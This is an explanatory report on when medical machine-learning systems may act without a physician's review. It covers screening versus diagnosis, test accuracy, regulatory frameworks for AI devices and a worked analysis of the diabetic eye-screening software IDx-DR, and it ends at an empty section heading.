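# Deciding when machine learning may bypass a physician's diagnosis

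## Screening, diagnosis and what it means to bypass a physician

Machine learning systems are programs that learn patterns from large sets of examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. In medicine, they look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, dense tissue (a risk factor for cancer) in mammograms and abnormal rhythms in heart tracings. Many give their output to a physician, who decides how to interpret it. Some have a machine-only role, which means their result takes effect before any physician has reviewed the patient's case. Hospitals, regulators and patients have to decide which machine-only roles to accept and which tasks to keep with physicians.

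In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to market IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA record, staff in a primary care office can take the pictures after a standard training course, even if they have never photographed an eye before. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) lists two possible results: either the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the patient should be retested in 12 months. CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, described IDx-DR as the first authorized device to give a screening decision without a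 clinician also having to interpret the image.

The other case is hypothetical. A patient with chest pain consults a system that asks about the pain, reads a heart tracing and a blood test, and tells the patient that the cause is, for example, acid reflux and not a heart attack. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, uses this pair to show how clinicians go wrong. The two conditions can feel alike, and reflux comes to mind first because it is more common. A person with diabetes whom the eye camera wrongly clears should get another test in a year, but a patient whose heart attack is missed could die before then.

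### What physicians do when they diagnose

Diagnosis means determining which condition a patient has, as a basis for treatment. The National Academies describe it as a loop. The physician gathers information by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. She compares her findings with what she knows about diseases and forms a working diagnosis, usually a list of candidates called a differential diagnosis. For each candidate, she works out what else she should find if the patient has that disease, then checks for it. The results make some candidates more likely and others less likely. When only one or two remain, she checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs and fits the patient's circumstances, and whether a single disease is enough to explain the signs.

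A physician has to stop testing at some point. Jerome Kassirer, a physician whom the committee quotes, calls a diagnosis a hypothesis about the patient's illness and holds that no number of tests can make it certain. The aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose a treatment well, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Delay in treating a tear in the body's main artery or a clot in the lung can do far more harm than unnecessary treatment, so physicians test and treat on fairly slight suspicion. When the treatment itself is dangerous, they wait for stronger evidence. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a judgement about harms, which somebody would still have to make even if a model estimated probabilities perfectly.

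The physician then tells the patient her conclusion and how sure she is of it, and she is responsible for that conclusion. De Boer and Kudina (2022) argue in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* that measurements of risk tend to miss some effects of machine learning, including a shift in how far anyone can hold doctors responsible for a diagnosis.

A model can take over one of these steps while a physician keeps the others. It can read an image, add possible diagnoses to the list, propose the next test or estimate how likely each disease is. Much of the effort has gone into reading images, which is only one part of testing. The National Academies divide a test into nine steps, from choosing and ordering it to acting on the result, and report that errors are least common in the analysis itself and more common at the start, when clinicians choose the test.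 That finding comes from laboratory medicine, and radiologists do misread scans, so a model that reads them more accurately would be useful. It would not help a patient whose doctor ordered the wrong scan. The only duty a model cannot take on is responsibility for the result, because nobody can discipline or sue a program. If the physician does not take responsibility, a hospital or manufacturer must.

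The two opening cases differ both in difficulty and in how much people have decided in advance. Before a patient sits down at the retinal camera, people have fixed the hypothesis (more than mild diabetic retinopathy), the information (two photographs of each eye) and the stopping rule (refer, test again in a year, or retake the pictures if they are poor). The software only interprets the photographs. Nobody has made these decisions for the chest-pain patient, so the system would have to choose its own questions, keep considering rival explanations and judge when it had enough information. Heart attacks make this hard because their symptoms vary. In older people, a heart attack may cause tiredness and confusion without chest pain, and clinicians miss heart attacks more often in women than in men, perhaps partly because women more often have symptoms such as abdominal pain or shortness of breath.

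### Why screening stands apart

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find those who need a diagnostic examination. Physicians distinguished it from diagnosis long before machine learning. The classic definition came from a 1951 conference held by the US Commission on Chronic Illness, and Wilson and Jungner (1968) adopted it in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a monograph for the World Health Organization. The definition describes screening as the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease using tests that staff can apply quickly. These tests separate people who seem well but probably have a disease from those who probably do not. The definition adds that "a screening test is not intended to be diagnostic" and that anyone with a positive or suspicious finding must go to a physician for diagnosis and treatment.

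In this scheme, the physician becomes involved after a positive result. The definition does not require a physician to carry out the test or to see the people it clears. Wilson and Jungner name saving highly trained people's time as one of the aims of screening, and expect less trained staff to run the tests "by hand or by automated means". In the public clinics they describe, auxiliary workers did the testing, and general practitioners heard about the positive results. So a person with a clear result could go home without a physician having examined them for the disease, decades before anyone proposed screening with neural networks. A machine-only role in screening therefore extends an old practice, while machine-only diagnosis would be a much sharper break.

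One reason to separate screening from diagnosis is that a patient with a complaint has come for help, whereas a person at a screening clinic is presumably well and someone else has gone looking for disease. Wilson and Jungner therefore argue that a physician owes a sick patient the accepted treatment even if science has not yet proved its value, but that those who seek out disease in people who feel well should first establish that earlier treatment gives a better outlook. Otherwise, the person may get only a warning. They cite lung cancer, where at least one survey of mass chest X-rays had found tumours before patients reported symptoms but had barely improved survival.

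Their ten principles for a screening programme follow from the same worry:

- The condition should be an important health problem, with a recognizable latent or early stage and a natural history that physicians adequately understand.
- There should be a suitable test, and the population should find it acceptable.
- There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis as well as treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat.
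- The cost should stand in reasonable proportion to medical spending as a whole, and the search for cases should continue over time instead of happening once.

Only the principle that the test be suitable directly concerns how well it performs. A more accurate model helps a programme meet that principle, and perhaps the one on cost, but does not affect the others. The principles were also less original than their fame suggests. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) compares them with an earlier list of ten criteria, which came out of the 1951 conference and was published by Levin in 1955, and finds that eight of those criteria resemble principles in the monograph. Specialists still discuss and apply the monograph's principles almost sixty years after it was published.

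Current usage is looser than the 1951 definition. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* describes this type of device as software for "diagnostic screening" and requires the labelling to warn that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only". That phrase combines two things the Commission kept separate, though Wilson and Jungner had already noted that a test may turn out to be diagnostic whatever its users intended. It is safer to classify a system by what happens to the patient after the result. By that standard IDx-DR does screening, because it sends people with a positive result to an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis.

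Much of the ethical debate developed around diagnosis rather than screening. Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for good health*, reviewed 103 works published up to 2018, 36 of them on diagnostics, but found little about public and population health, the field to which screening programmes belong. Arguments made about diagnosis may not apply to screening.

### How to measure a test

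Investigators judge a test against a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who really has the condition. For IDx-DR, this was a panel of three experienced readers at a specialist centre, who graded wider-field photographs of the same patients' eyes and settled disagreements by majority vote.

Wilson and Jungner illustrate the remaining measures with a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, of whom 20 are anaemic. The test measures haemoglobin, the substance in blood that carries oxygen, and counts anyone below a chosen level as positive. The table gives their figures for two such levels, measured in grams per 100 millilitres of blood. The predictive values are calculated from their counts.

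| Measure | Meaning | Level of 12 g | Level of 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the tested group that has the condition | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the test flags | 19 of 20 (95%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the test clears | 70 of 80 (88%) | 78 of 80 (98%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are correct | 19 of 29 (66%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
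| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are correct | 70 of 71 (99%) | 78 of 83 (94%) |

Raising the cut-off from 10 to 12 finds four more anaemic people but sends eight more healthy people for an unnecessary examination. Both columns use the same blood test, and the choice between the two cut-offs depends on which mistake someone considers worse. The same choice arises for any model that produces a score and needs a cut-off.

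Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right among people whose condition is already known. A patient with a result needs to know how likely that result is to be right, which depends heavily on prevalence, or how common the disease is in the group tested. If the 12-gram test is given to 1,000 people of whom only 20 are anaemic, it still finds 19 of them, but it also flags about 120 of the 980 who are not. Roughly one positive in seven is then correct, compared with two in three before. Screening usually happens in groups where few people have the disease, which is a second reason to follow a positive screening result with a diagnostic examination. Clinicians also forget the effect of prevalence, and the National Academies mention physicians who took a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient as proof of infection.

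Wilson and Jungner describe a further difficulty, which they call the border-line problem. Blood pressure, blood sugar and pressure in the eye vary smoothly across a population, with no gap between the healthy and the ill, so "disease" begins where somebody draws the line. Strictly speaking, they say, sensitivity and specificity then lose their meaning, because everyone beyond the line counts as diseased and there can be no false positives. The measures stay useful in practice because tests rely on indirect signs and make errors. But the reference standard still depends on where the line was drawn. "More than mild" retinopathy, for example, starts at a chosen grade on a severity scale, and a model that matches the readers perfectly also reproduces that choice. Wilson and Jungner wanted randomized trials of treatment to settle where such lines should go, and a model's accuracy, however high,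 cannot replace those trials.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. De Boer and Kudina write that the people involved in a clinical diagnosis often do not know how the system reached it, and that critics fear this leaves those people less able to question it. Opacity has at least three causes, which call for different remedies, though writers tend to treat it as a single property.

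Complexity is the most familiar reason that a model is hard to understand. Deep learning, which most image-reading systems use, passes a picture through many layers of simple calculating units, and nobody can keep track of how they all work together. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, a magazine article from the early years of deep learning in hospitals, the MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay says that such models can detect visual patterns too subtle for the human eye. Publishing the entire program would not make those patterns visible. Researchers have tried using heat maps to mark the parts of an image that most influenced a result, but Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University says in the same article that these maps often show no real connection between the model's input and its output.

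Trade secrecy can make even a simple model opaque, and disclosure fully removes this kind of opacity. But disclosure can be partial. IDx gave the FDA a description of its algorithms, while the labelling must tell users about the type of image, the outputs, the warnings and the test results, but not the algorithms. A regulator may therefore be able to examine a model that a clinic has to take on trust.

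The remaining cause is a gap in medical knowledge. Suppose a one-line formula predicted kidney failure from the width of a blood vessel in the eye. Anyone could do the calculation, and the manufacturer could print the formula on the box, but no physician could explain why the vessel's width is related to kidney failure. Only medical research would close that gap. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, makes the related point in Undark that much of established medicine is also a black box. Barzilay adds that clinicians do not really understand the MRI scanners they use every day. Her comparison is weaker than it looks, because clinicians can rely on physicists who understand the scanners very well, while there may be nobody who understands a large neural network that well.

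### What a limit can be

A domain limit is a rule that reserves a class of diagnostic tasks for physicians, whatever models are available. A usable limit names a task, a patient group, a setting, a consequence, or some combination of these, so "computers should not diagnose" is too vague. The conditions on IDx-DR apply to a single product, but they cover all four. The device may be used only to detect diabetic retinopathy, and users must not rely on it to find glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may also be at higher risk. The patients must be adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The setting must include one specified camera model. A result can lead to a referral or another test, but never directly to treatment.

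The law restricts IDx-DR to sale by a physician or on a physician's order, and the labelling instructs physicians to look at the results and advise patients about referral. The system still bypasses the specialist who would otherwise have read the photographs. A family doctor who glances at a printout marked "negative" has no reading of her own to compare it with. Physician review, in the sense that matters for safety, means that a physician examines the case and can change the result before it takes effect.

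Limits also differ in what would end them. A provisional limit lapses when stated evidence or safeguards exist. For example, a rule might require physicians to see every patient with chest pain until a trial has shown that a system misses no more heart attacks than they do. A categorical limit would remain however accurate a model became. Someone might hold that a patient with a fatal illness should hear of it from a person who can answer for the judgement, and a model that read scans better would not change that view. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, asks in Undark whether medicine will hold machines "hostage to being explainable" before it uses them. A rule requiring explainability would be provisional, because explainability is a safeguard and the rule would lapse for any model that provided it.

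People who defend a limit on machine diagnosis often leave unclear whether they mean it to be provisional or permanent. The difference matters because evidence can remove a provisional limit. If the only reason to keep a physician is that models make too many mistakes, that reason weakens as models improve. The concerns that de Boer and Kudina raise about responsibility, and about how doctors and patients understand each other, might support a firmer limit. Their paper also claims that machine learning will not remove doctors from diagnosis any time soon and should count at most as an addition to it. This is a forecast, and even if it proves right, it gives no reason to refuse a system that could do the job.

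## Describing the role the model would take

Deciding whether a program may bypass a physician's diagnosis starts with describing the program's role, because the consequences of an error depend on that role. Suppose a program estimates from a CT scan of the head how likely it is that the patient is bleeding inside the skull. One hospital uses the estimate to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist (a physician who interprets scans) still reads every scan. Another hospital sends patients home when the estimate is low, without anyone reading their scans. Although the program is equally accurate in both hospitals, a patient whose bleed it misses waits longer for a radiologist in the first and is sent home in the second.

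Six questions describe a role well enough to argue about it:

1. What does the output cause? It may only add to what someone knows, or it may reorder a queue, book an appointment, end an investigation or start a drug. A result of "normal" has effects too, because people usually stop looking once they have it.
2. Who receives it? A specialist can compare it with her own reading of the image. A family doctor often cannot, and a patient at home usually has nothing to compare it with.
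3. Can anyone check it before it takes effect? That person needs the skill to judge the case, access to the underlying images or findings, enough time, and the power to change the result.
4. What follows a wrong positive, and what follows a wrong negative? The two need separate answers, since the harm may fall on different people. A false alarm about a bleed delays everyone else in the queue, while a miss delays the patient who is bleeding.
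5. Can the error be undone? An unnecessary appointment wastes an afternoon, but nobody can restore dead brain tissue. Some errors are reversible only for a while.
6. Will another test catch it? A repeat test helps if the disease progresses slowly and the repeat does not fail for the same reason. A model that misses a faint type of tumour this year may well miss it again next year.

The third question determines whether a physician's review is real. The last three determine how much it matters if there is none.

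### The FDA's two-axis framework

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, is the most recent official attempt to describe roles. It concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Such a device may accept any question and answer similar questions differently, so it is harder to specify in advance what people will use it for.

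The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA says the paper proposes no change in how the agency regulates these devices and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. In its press release, the FDA called the framework "possible" and invited comments until 19 October. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has since said that formal guidance is the goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

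One axis of the framework is activity, or how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions along it with the FDA's examples:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
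- Action under a clinician's supervision. Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and initiating a set of clinical orders.
- Fully autonomous action, where the software does such things without supervision.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, and a function can be high on one and low on the other. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists more of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, as does advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin, even though the software only provides information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving (thrombolytic)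 drugs for a stroke. These drugs can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by a bleed.

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction does not make the instruction less directive. It would assess a chatbot over a realistic conversation, because an exchange that starts with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. Software that advises people on where to seek care can send them to too little care or too much, and the FDA counts sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm. The FDA is also considering placing functions higher on the consequence axis when users cannot check the output. These include some functions aimed at patients, as well as laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing even when they don't tell anyone what to do.

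The FDA would use a device's place on the grid to guide how much evidence it expects, including in a proposed competency assessment loosely modelled on how physicians qualify. Covington points out that the FDA has not yet said how much scrutiny devices in each region of the grid would face, or how the grid relates to the existing legal classes of device.

### Criticisms of the axes

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes with ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She treats activity as a proxy for probability, because a more autonomous function has less oversight to stop an error. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the model is wrong, which neither axis shows. An autonomous system that rarely errs could harm fewer people than an advisory system that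 often errs and whose users usually follow it. The grid can show where an error would be dangerous, but the error rate has to be measured separately.

According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA asked whether these were the right dimensions and whether it should add others. It received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the views in them as competing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but objects to how the FDA has defined them. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, so it has an interest in lighter requirements, but its main complaint holds up. The FDA has said that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but it has not said what does. Two manufacturers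 could therefore place similar products differently on the axes, and two reviewers could disagree about both placements. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from several fields of medicine.

It also raises a concern about sharp boundaries. If a small change in how a company describes its product moves the product into a much more demanding category, the company will design around the boundary and may leave the risk unchanged. Requirements that rise gradually would reduce that incentive.

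The Chamber argues that software is not riskier simply because a patient uses it. A tool that gathers information for a later appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a medicine today, and the Chamber wants the consequence axis to reflect the whole path from output to action, including who reviews the output and how urgent the case is. The whole path does matter, but a function's position on the activity axis already depends partly on whether someone reviews its output, so this proposal would count the reviewer twice. The FDA creates a similar problem when it moves functions up the consequence axis because users cannot check them. A high position could then mean either that an error would do grave harm or only that nobody would notice it. A competent reviewer can catch errors but does not make a stroke drug less dangerous. It is cleaner to separate the chance of catching an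 error from the harm it would do if missed, as the list of six questions does, and to use the consequence axis only for the harm.

### Older ways of classifying roles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published risk categories for medical software in 2014. The categories combine two factors. The first is whether the software's information is used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management (for example, by guiding the next test), or only to inform management. The second is whether the patient's situation is critical, serious or non-serious. Software that diagnoses or treats in a critical situation falls into category IV, the highest, and software that informs management in a non-serious one falls into category I. The FDA used these terms in a 2019 draft guidance on decision support. Mondaq's *Clarifying Clinical Decision Support* reports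 that the draft's definition of decision support excluded software that drives management, treats or diagnoses.

The Forum's categories do not separate supervised from unsupervised use. A program that diagnoses strokes gets the same category whether a neurologist confirms each diagnosis or nobody does. The FDA's activity axis does make this distinction, which matters most in deciding whether a program may bypass a physician.

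The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes US physicians use, takes almost the opposite approach and classifies the work a machine does for the physician. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures data in a clinically meaningful way. A physician still has to interpret the output of both. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusions. The association further divides autonomous software into systems whose suggestions need a physician's action to take effect, systems that start an action but give the physician a chance to override it, and systems whose decisions stand unless a physician contests them.

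These subdivisions describe what happens if the physician does nothing, which the FDA's category of supervised action leaves vague. They also show that an "autonomous" system can reach its own conclusion and then wait for a physician to act. But the association's scheme does not account for consequences, so a program that identifies harmless moles can share a category with one that identifies strokes.

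All three schemes also leave out how many people the software affects. An older discussion draft for a US working group on health software, *Dimensions of Assessing Risk of Patient Harm*, rated software as riskier when it affected more people, with fewer than 100 at the low end. That figure looks dated now, but the reasoning is sound, because a flaw in a model can harm patients in every clinic that uses it, not just the patients of one physician with a bad habit.

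### Six roles on the grid

The table places six roles on the FDA's axes. The placements are this report's judgements, not the FDA's. Several of the roles need no generative AI, but the axes still apply to them because neither depends on how a model produces its output. The last two rows assume that no clinician reviews the case first.

| Role | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
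| Flagging urgent scans | Action-directing information | Limited if the queue is short, severe if it is long |
| Replacing one of two readers | Supervised action | Serious |
| Ruling out normal images | Fully autonomous action | Serious |
| Referring from screening | Fully autonomous action | Moderate |
| Naming a diagnosis in a patient with symptoms | Fully autonomous action | Limited to severe, depending on the possible diseases |
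| Starting treatment | Fully autonomous action | Limited to severe, depending on the treatment |

When a model flags urgent scans, the radiologist reads those first and still makes every diagnosis. But the role is machine-only in one narrow respect, because the scans are reordered before any physician has looked at them. If the model misses an urgent scan, that scan waits behind all the flagged ones, and the patient may wait longer than she would have without the model. Ten extra minutes might matter for a stroke, though they rarely will for a suspected lung nodule.

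In some breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and colleagues settle any disagreement. If a model replaces one of the two, a physician still examines every image and can object when the model clears it. A cancer is then missed at this stage only if both readers miss it. If each reader missed 20% of cancers and their errors were unrelated, they would both miss the same 4%. But a faint tumour is often hard for everyone to see, so the true figure could be as high as 20%. A miss is serious because it delays treatment, but the model's role is not fully autonomous because the second reader remains.

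The same model could instead rule out normal mammograms, so that nobody reads the ones it clears. A missed cancer is just as harmful as before, so the two roles share a position on the consequence axis, but now no physician has a chance to catch the mistake. A false positive does little harm in this role because a radiologist reads the image, as she would have without the model. A hospital that wants to rule out images should therefore worry far more about the model's misses than about its false positives.

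Referral from screening is harder to classify. IDx-DR's role is in substance autonomous action, because a negative result takes effect without a specialist's review, even though an instruction to see an eye specialist sounds like action-directing information. The consequences of an error are moderate because a false positive leads to an unnecessary eye examination, and the yearly retest may catch a false negative. However, the retest depends on the patient coming back, and some lost sight cannot be recovered.

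The FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as an action, which makes sense because a diagnosis directs the treatment and often ends the search for other causes. It also complicates the fourth question on the list, because one wrong diagnosis can be two errors. If a system tells a patient with a heart attack that she has acid reflux, it has made a false positive for reflux and a false negative for the heart attack, and she may leave with an antacid. A system that could only confuse one mild rash with another would pose much less risk.

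Starting treatment is the furthest a model can go along the activity axis, since the treatment itself can do harm. This role's position on the other axis still varies, as the FDA's strep and stroke examples show. The six roles therefore do not run in order from safe to dangerous. A model that autonomously prescribes for confirmed strep throat may put a patient at less risk than one that clears mammograms, even though prescribing is the more active role.

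### When the label does not match the role

These placements depend on accurate descriptions of the model's role, and familiar labels can mislead. "Decision support" is an especially broad term, which for the FDA includes reminders, reference material, order sets and diagnostic support. The term implies that someone other than the model decides. Hogan Lovells' *Clarifying Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes how the FDA, in its 2019 draft, tried to make that meaningful by asking companies to explain the data and logic behind a recommendation in plain language, so that a professional could evaluate its basis independently.

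An explanation doesn't help a physician who has no time to read it. If a system produces 100 recommendations during a shift and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than eight hours. The physician will check a few and accept the rest. The model has then made the decision for those remaining patients, and its role is machine-only even if the manual specifies a different role. The same could happen with new tools that draft chest X-ray reports. Mondaq describes two such products, from Cognita and Aidoc, whose drafts the companies intend a radiologist to review. The role is supervised if the radiologist examines the X-ray before signing, but close to autonomous if she only corrects the prose.

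A triage tool's role can change without anyone altering the software. Suppose a department receives 300 scans a day and has enough radiologists to read 240. A model sorts the scans by urgency, and the 60 least urgent wait until the next day, when most of the 300 new scans go ahead of them. Radiologists may never read the scans at the bottom. Officially the model only sets priorities, but for those patients it rules out disease, and nobody has tested whether it does that safely. The hospital may not find out for some time. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, warns that failures of radiology AI can be silent and show up as missed findings, delayed diagnoses or inappropriate triage.

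In October 2025, a petition asked the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from review before sale. The agency refused, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Although review before sale can test the role a manufacturer declares for a model, it cannot ensure that a hospital has enough radiologists to keep the model in that role.

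A useful description covers the worst days of normal operation as well as the intended workflow, and it states what happens to a result when nobody responds. "The model prioritizes scans" omits this. The hospital can check a statement like "A radiologist reads every scan within 24 hours, and the model changes only the order" against its own records. For decision support, the relevant records show how long physicians spend on each case and how often they change the model's result. If they rarely change it, the model may usually be right or nobody may be checking, so the hospital also needs to re-examine a sample of the accepted cases.

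## Counting the errors: diabetic eye screening as a worked case

The FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, so researchers have had years to check it in ordinary clinics. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such software. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have it. To judge whether the software should decide without a specialist, a clinic needs to know how many people with a negative result have the disease and how many healthy people are referred.

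### The trial behind the authorization

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices in the first half of 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. After four hours of training, the practices' own staff photographed participants' retinas. If the software rejected three attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. Almost a quarter of participants needed drops.

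An expert photographer then took a second set of pictures of the same eyes, which showed depth and covered more than twice as much of the retina. The panel of three readers graded these without knowing what the software had found. The photographer also made OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section and reveal macular oedema, a swelling at its centre. IDx paid for the trial, so to limit its influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final.

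Both IDx-DR and the readers produced a usable result for 819 people. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them. IDx-DR flagged 173 of these and missed 25. Of the other 621, it cleared 556 and wrongly flagged 65. After statistical adjustment, the published sensitivity is 87.2% and the published specificity is 90.7%.

The adjustment accounts for a change in recruitment. Partway through, the team began looking for people with high blood sugar to get enough cases of retinopathy. About 32% of the 319 people it found this way had the disease, compared with about 19% of the other 500. The team corrected the specificity for this, raising it from 89.5% to 90.7%, but did not adjust the sensitivity. People with poorly controlled diabetes may have more advanced eye disease, which is easier to see, so the sensitivity in an ordinary clinic could be slightly lower than 87.2%.

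The paper compares its results with goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the trial formally tested only whether the true values were above 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that IDx-DR finds more than 85% of cases.

The headline figures also leave out people without a result. The software could not grade the photographs of 33 people, 4% of those whose eyes the readers had fully graded, and ten of the 33 had retinopathy. If a clinic sends all such people to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with retinopathy (88%) reach one, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home. For another 40 people, the reference grading was incomplete. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

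Most of the cases the software missed were milder than those it caught. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. When the team also counted swelling that only the OCT scans revealed, the software had flagged 47 of 51.

The system, which works without a physician, misses about 13% of people with the disease, but specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. They do not give the matching specificities, and an examiner who rarely diagnoses retinopathy will miss many cases but raise few false alarms.

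### The same accuracy in two groups of patients

Suppose a health system uses IDx-DR on 10,000 people and its accuracy is exactly as published. The table shows the results if 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy, and if 50% do.

| | 10% have the disease | 50% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Correctly referred | 872 | 4,360 |
| Missed | 128 | 640 |
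| Wrongly referred | 837 | 465 |
| Correctly cleared | 8,163 | 4,535 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 51% | 90% |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 98.5% | 87.6% |

Almost half of the referrals in the first group are unnecessary, while nearly all of those in the second are justified. But a negative result is wrong for only about one person in 65 in the first group, compared with about one in eight in the second. Patients with a negative result therefore have good reason to feel reassured in the first group and much less in the second.

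Danish researchers have seen this effect with RetinaLyze, an older and simpler program that counts red spots on the retina. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues tested it in ten general practices, where few patients had retinopathy (*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, 2026). Only 31.1% of its positive results were correct, compared with 73.6% in an earlier Danish hospital study of the same software, where the disease was more common. Its negative results were correct more often in general practice (98.3%) than in the hospital (92.1%). The studies differed somewhat in design, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

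A poor test can also have a high share of correct negatives. A program that cleared everyone without examining any photographs would be right 90% of the time in the table's first group and about 94% of the time in the Danish practices. That 94% is the baseline for judging RetinaLyze's 98.3%. The software missed five of the 19 diseased eyes in the Danish study. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%.

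### Weighing misses against unnecessary referrals

The table counts two kinds of error but does not compare them. Net benefit is a measure that does, by asking how many unnecessary referrals someone would accept in order to find one more case. It starts from p, the probability of disease at which a referral becomes worthwhile. If p is 0.1, a patient with a 10% chance of retinopathy is just worth referring. Out of ten such patients, one has the disease and nine do not, so whoever chose that value considers one found case worth nine unnecessary appointments. Each unnecessary referral then counts one ninth as much as a found case, which is p/(1 − p). With n for the number of people tested, the formula is:

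Net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

In the group where 10% have the disease, IDx-DR finds 872 cases and makes 837 unnecessary referrals. Subtracting a ninth of 837, or 93, from 872 leaves a net benefit of 779, or 0.078 per person tested. Referring everyone without using the software finds all 1,000 cases but makes 9,000 unnecessary referrals. A ninth of 9,000 is 1,000, so the net benefit is 0. Referring nobody also has a net benefit of 0, so the software is the best of these three options.

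When 50% of people have the disease, the software scores 0.431 and referring everyone scores 0.444. The software now does worse because it misses 640 cases and saves too few appointments to make up for them.

The reversal is easier to see for a single patient. At 50% prevalence, a person with a negative result still has a 12.4% chance of having retinopathy. Anyone who thinks a 10% chance justifies a referral should refer her despite the result, so the test was pointless. At 10% prevalence, the chance after a negative result is 1.5%, well below that 10% threshold. With these accuracy figures and this threshold, the software stops being useful once about 44% of the people tested have the disease.

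The threshold matters as much as the prevalence. Suppose the condition were so dangerous that a 1% chance of having it justified sending the patient to a specialist, as might be true of a heart attack. A model with the same accuracy would then do worse than referring everyone, even at 10% prevalence, by 0.086 to 0.091. If specialists were so scarce that only a 60% chance justified an appointment, the model would do worse than referring nobody, because barely half of its referrals are correct. The threshold p depends on how bad a missed case is, how much an unnecessary appointment burdens the patient and who else is waiting for that appointment, so no trial of the software can supply it.

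A model can still beat referring everyone at a prevalence of 50%. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, a 2025 review, reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt, another autonomous system for the same disease. With p at 0.1, EyeArt would score 0.473 at that prevalence, more than referring everyone would. Its higher sensitivity outweighs the extra false alarms. However, the two manufacturers' trials used different patients, so this calculation does not show that EyeArt is the better product.

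### Results in ordinary clinics

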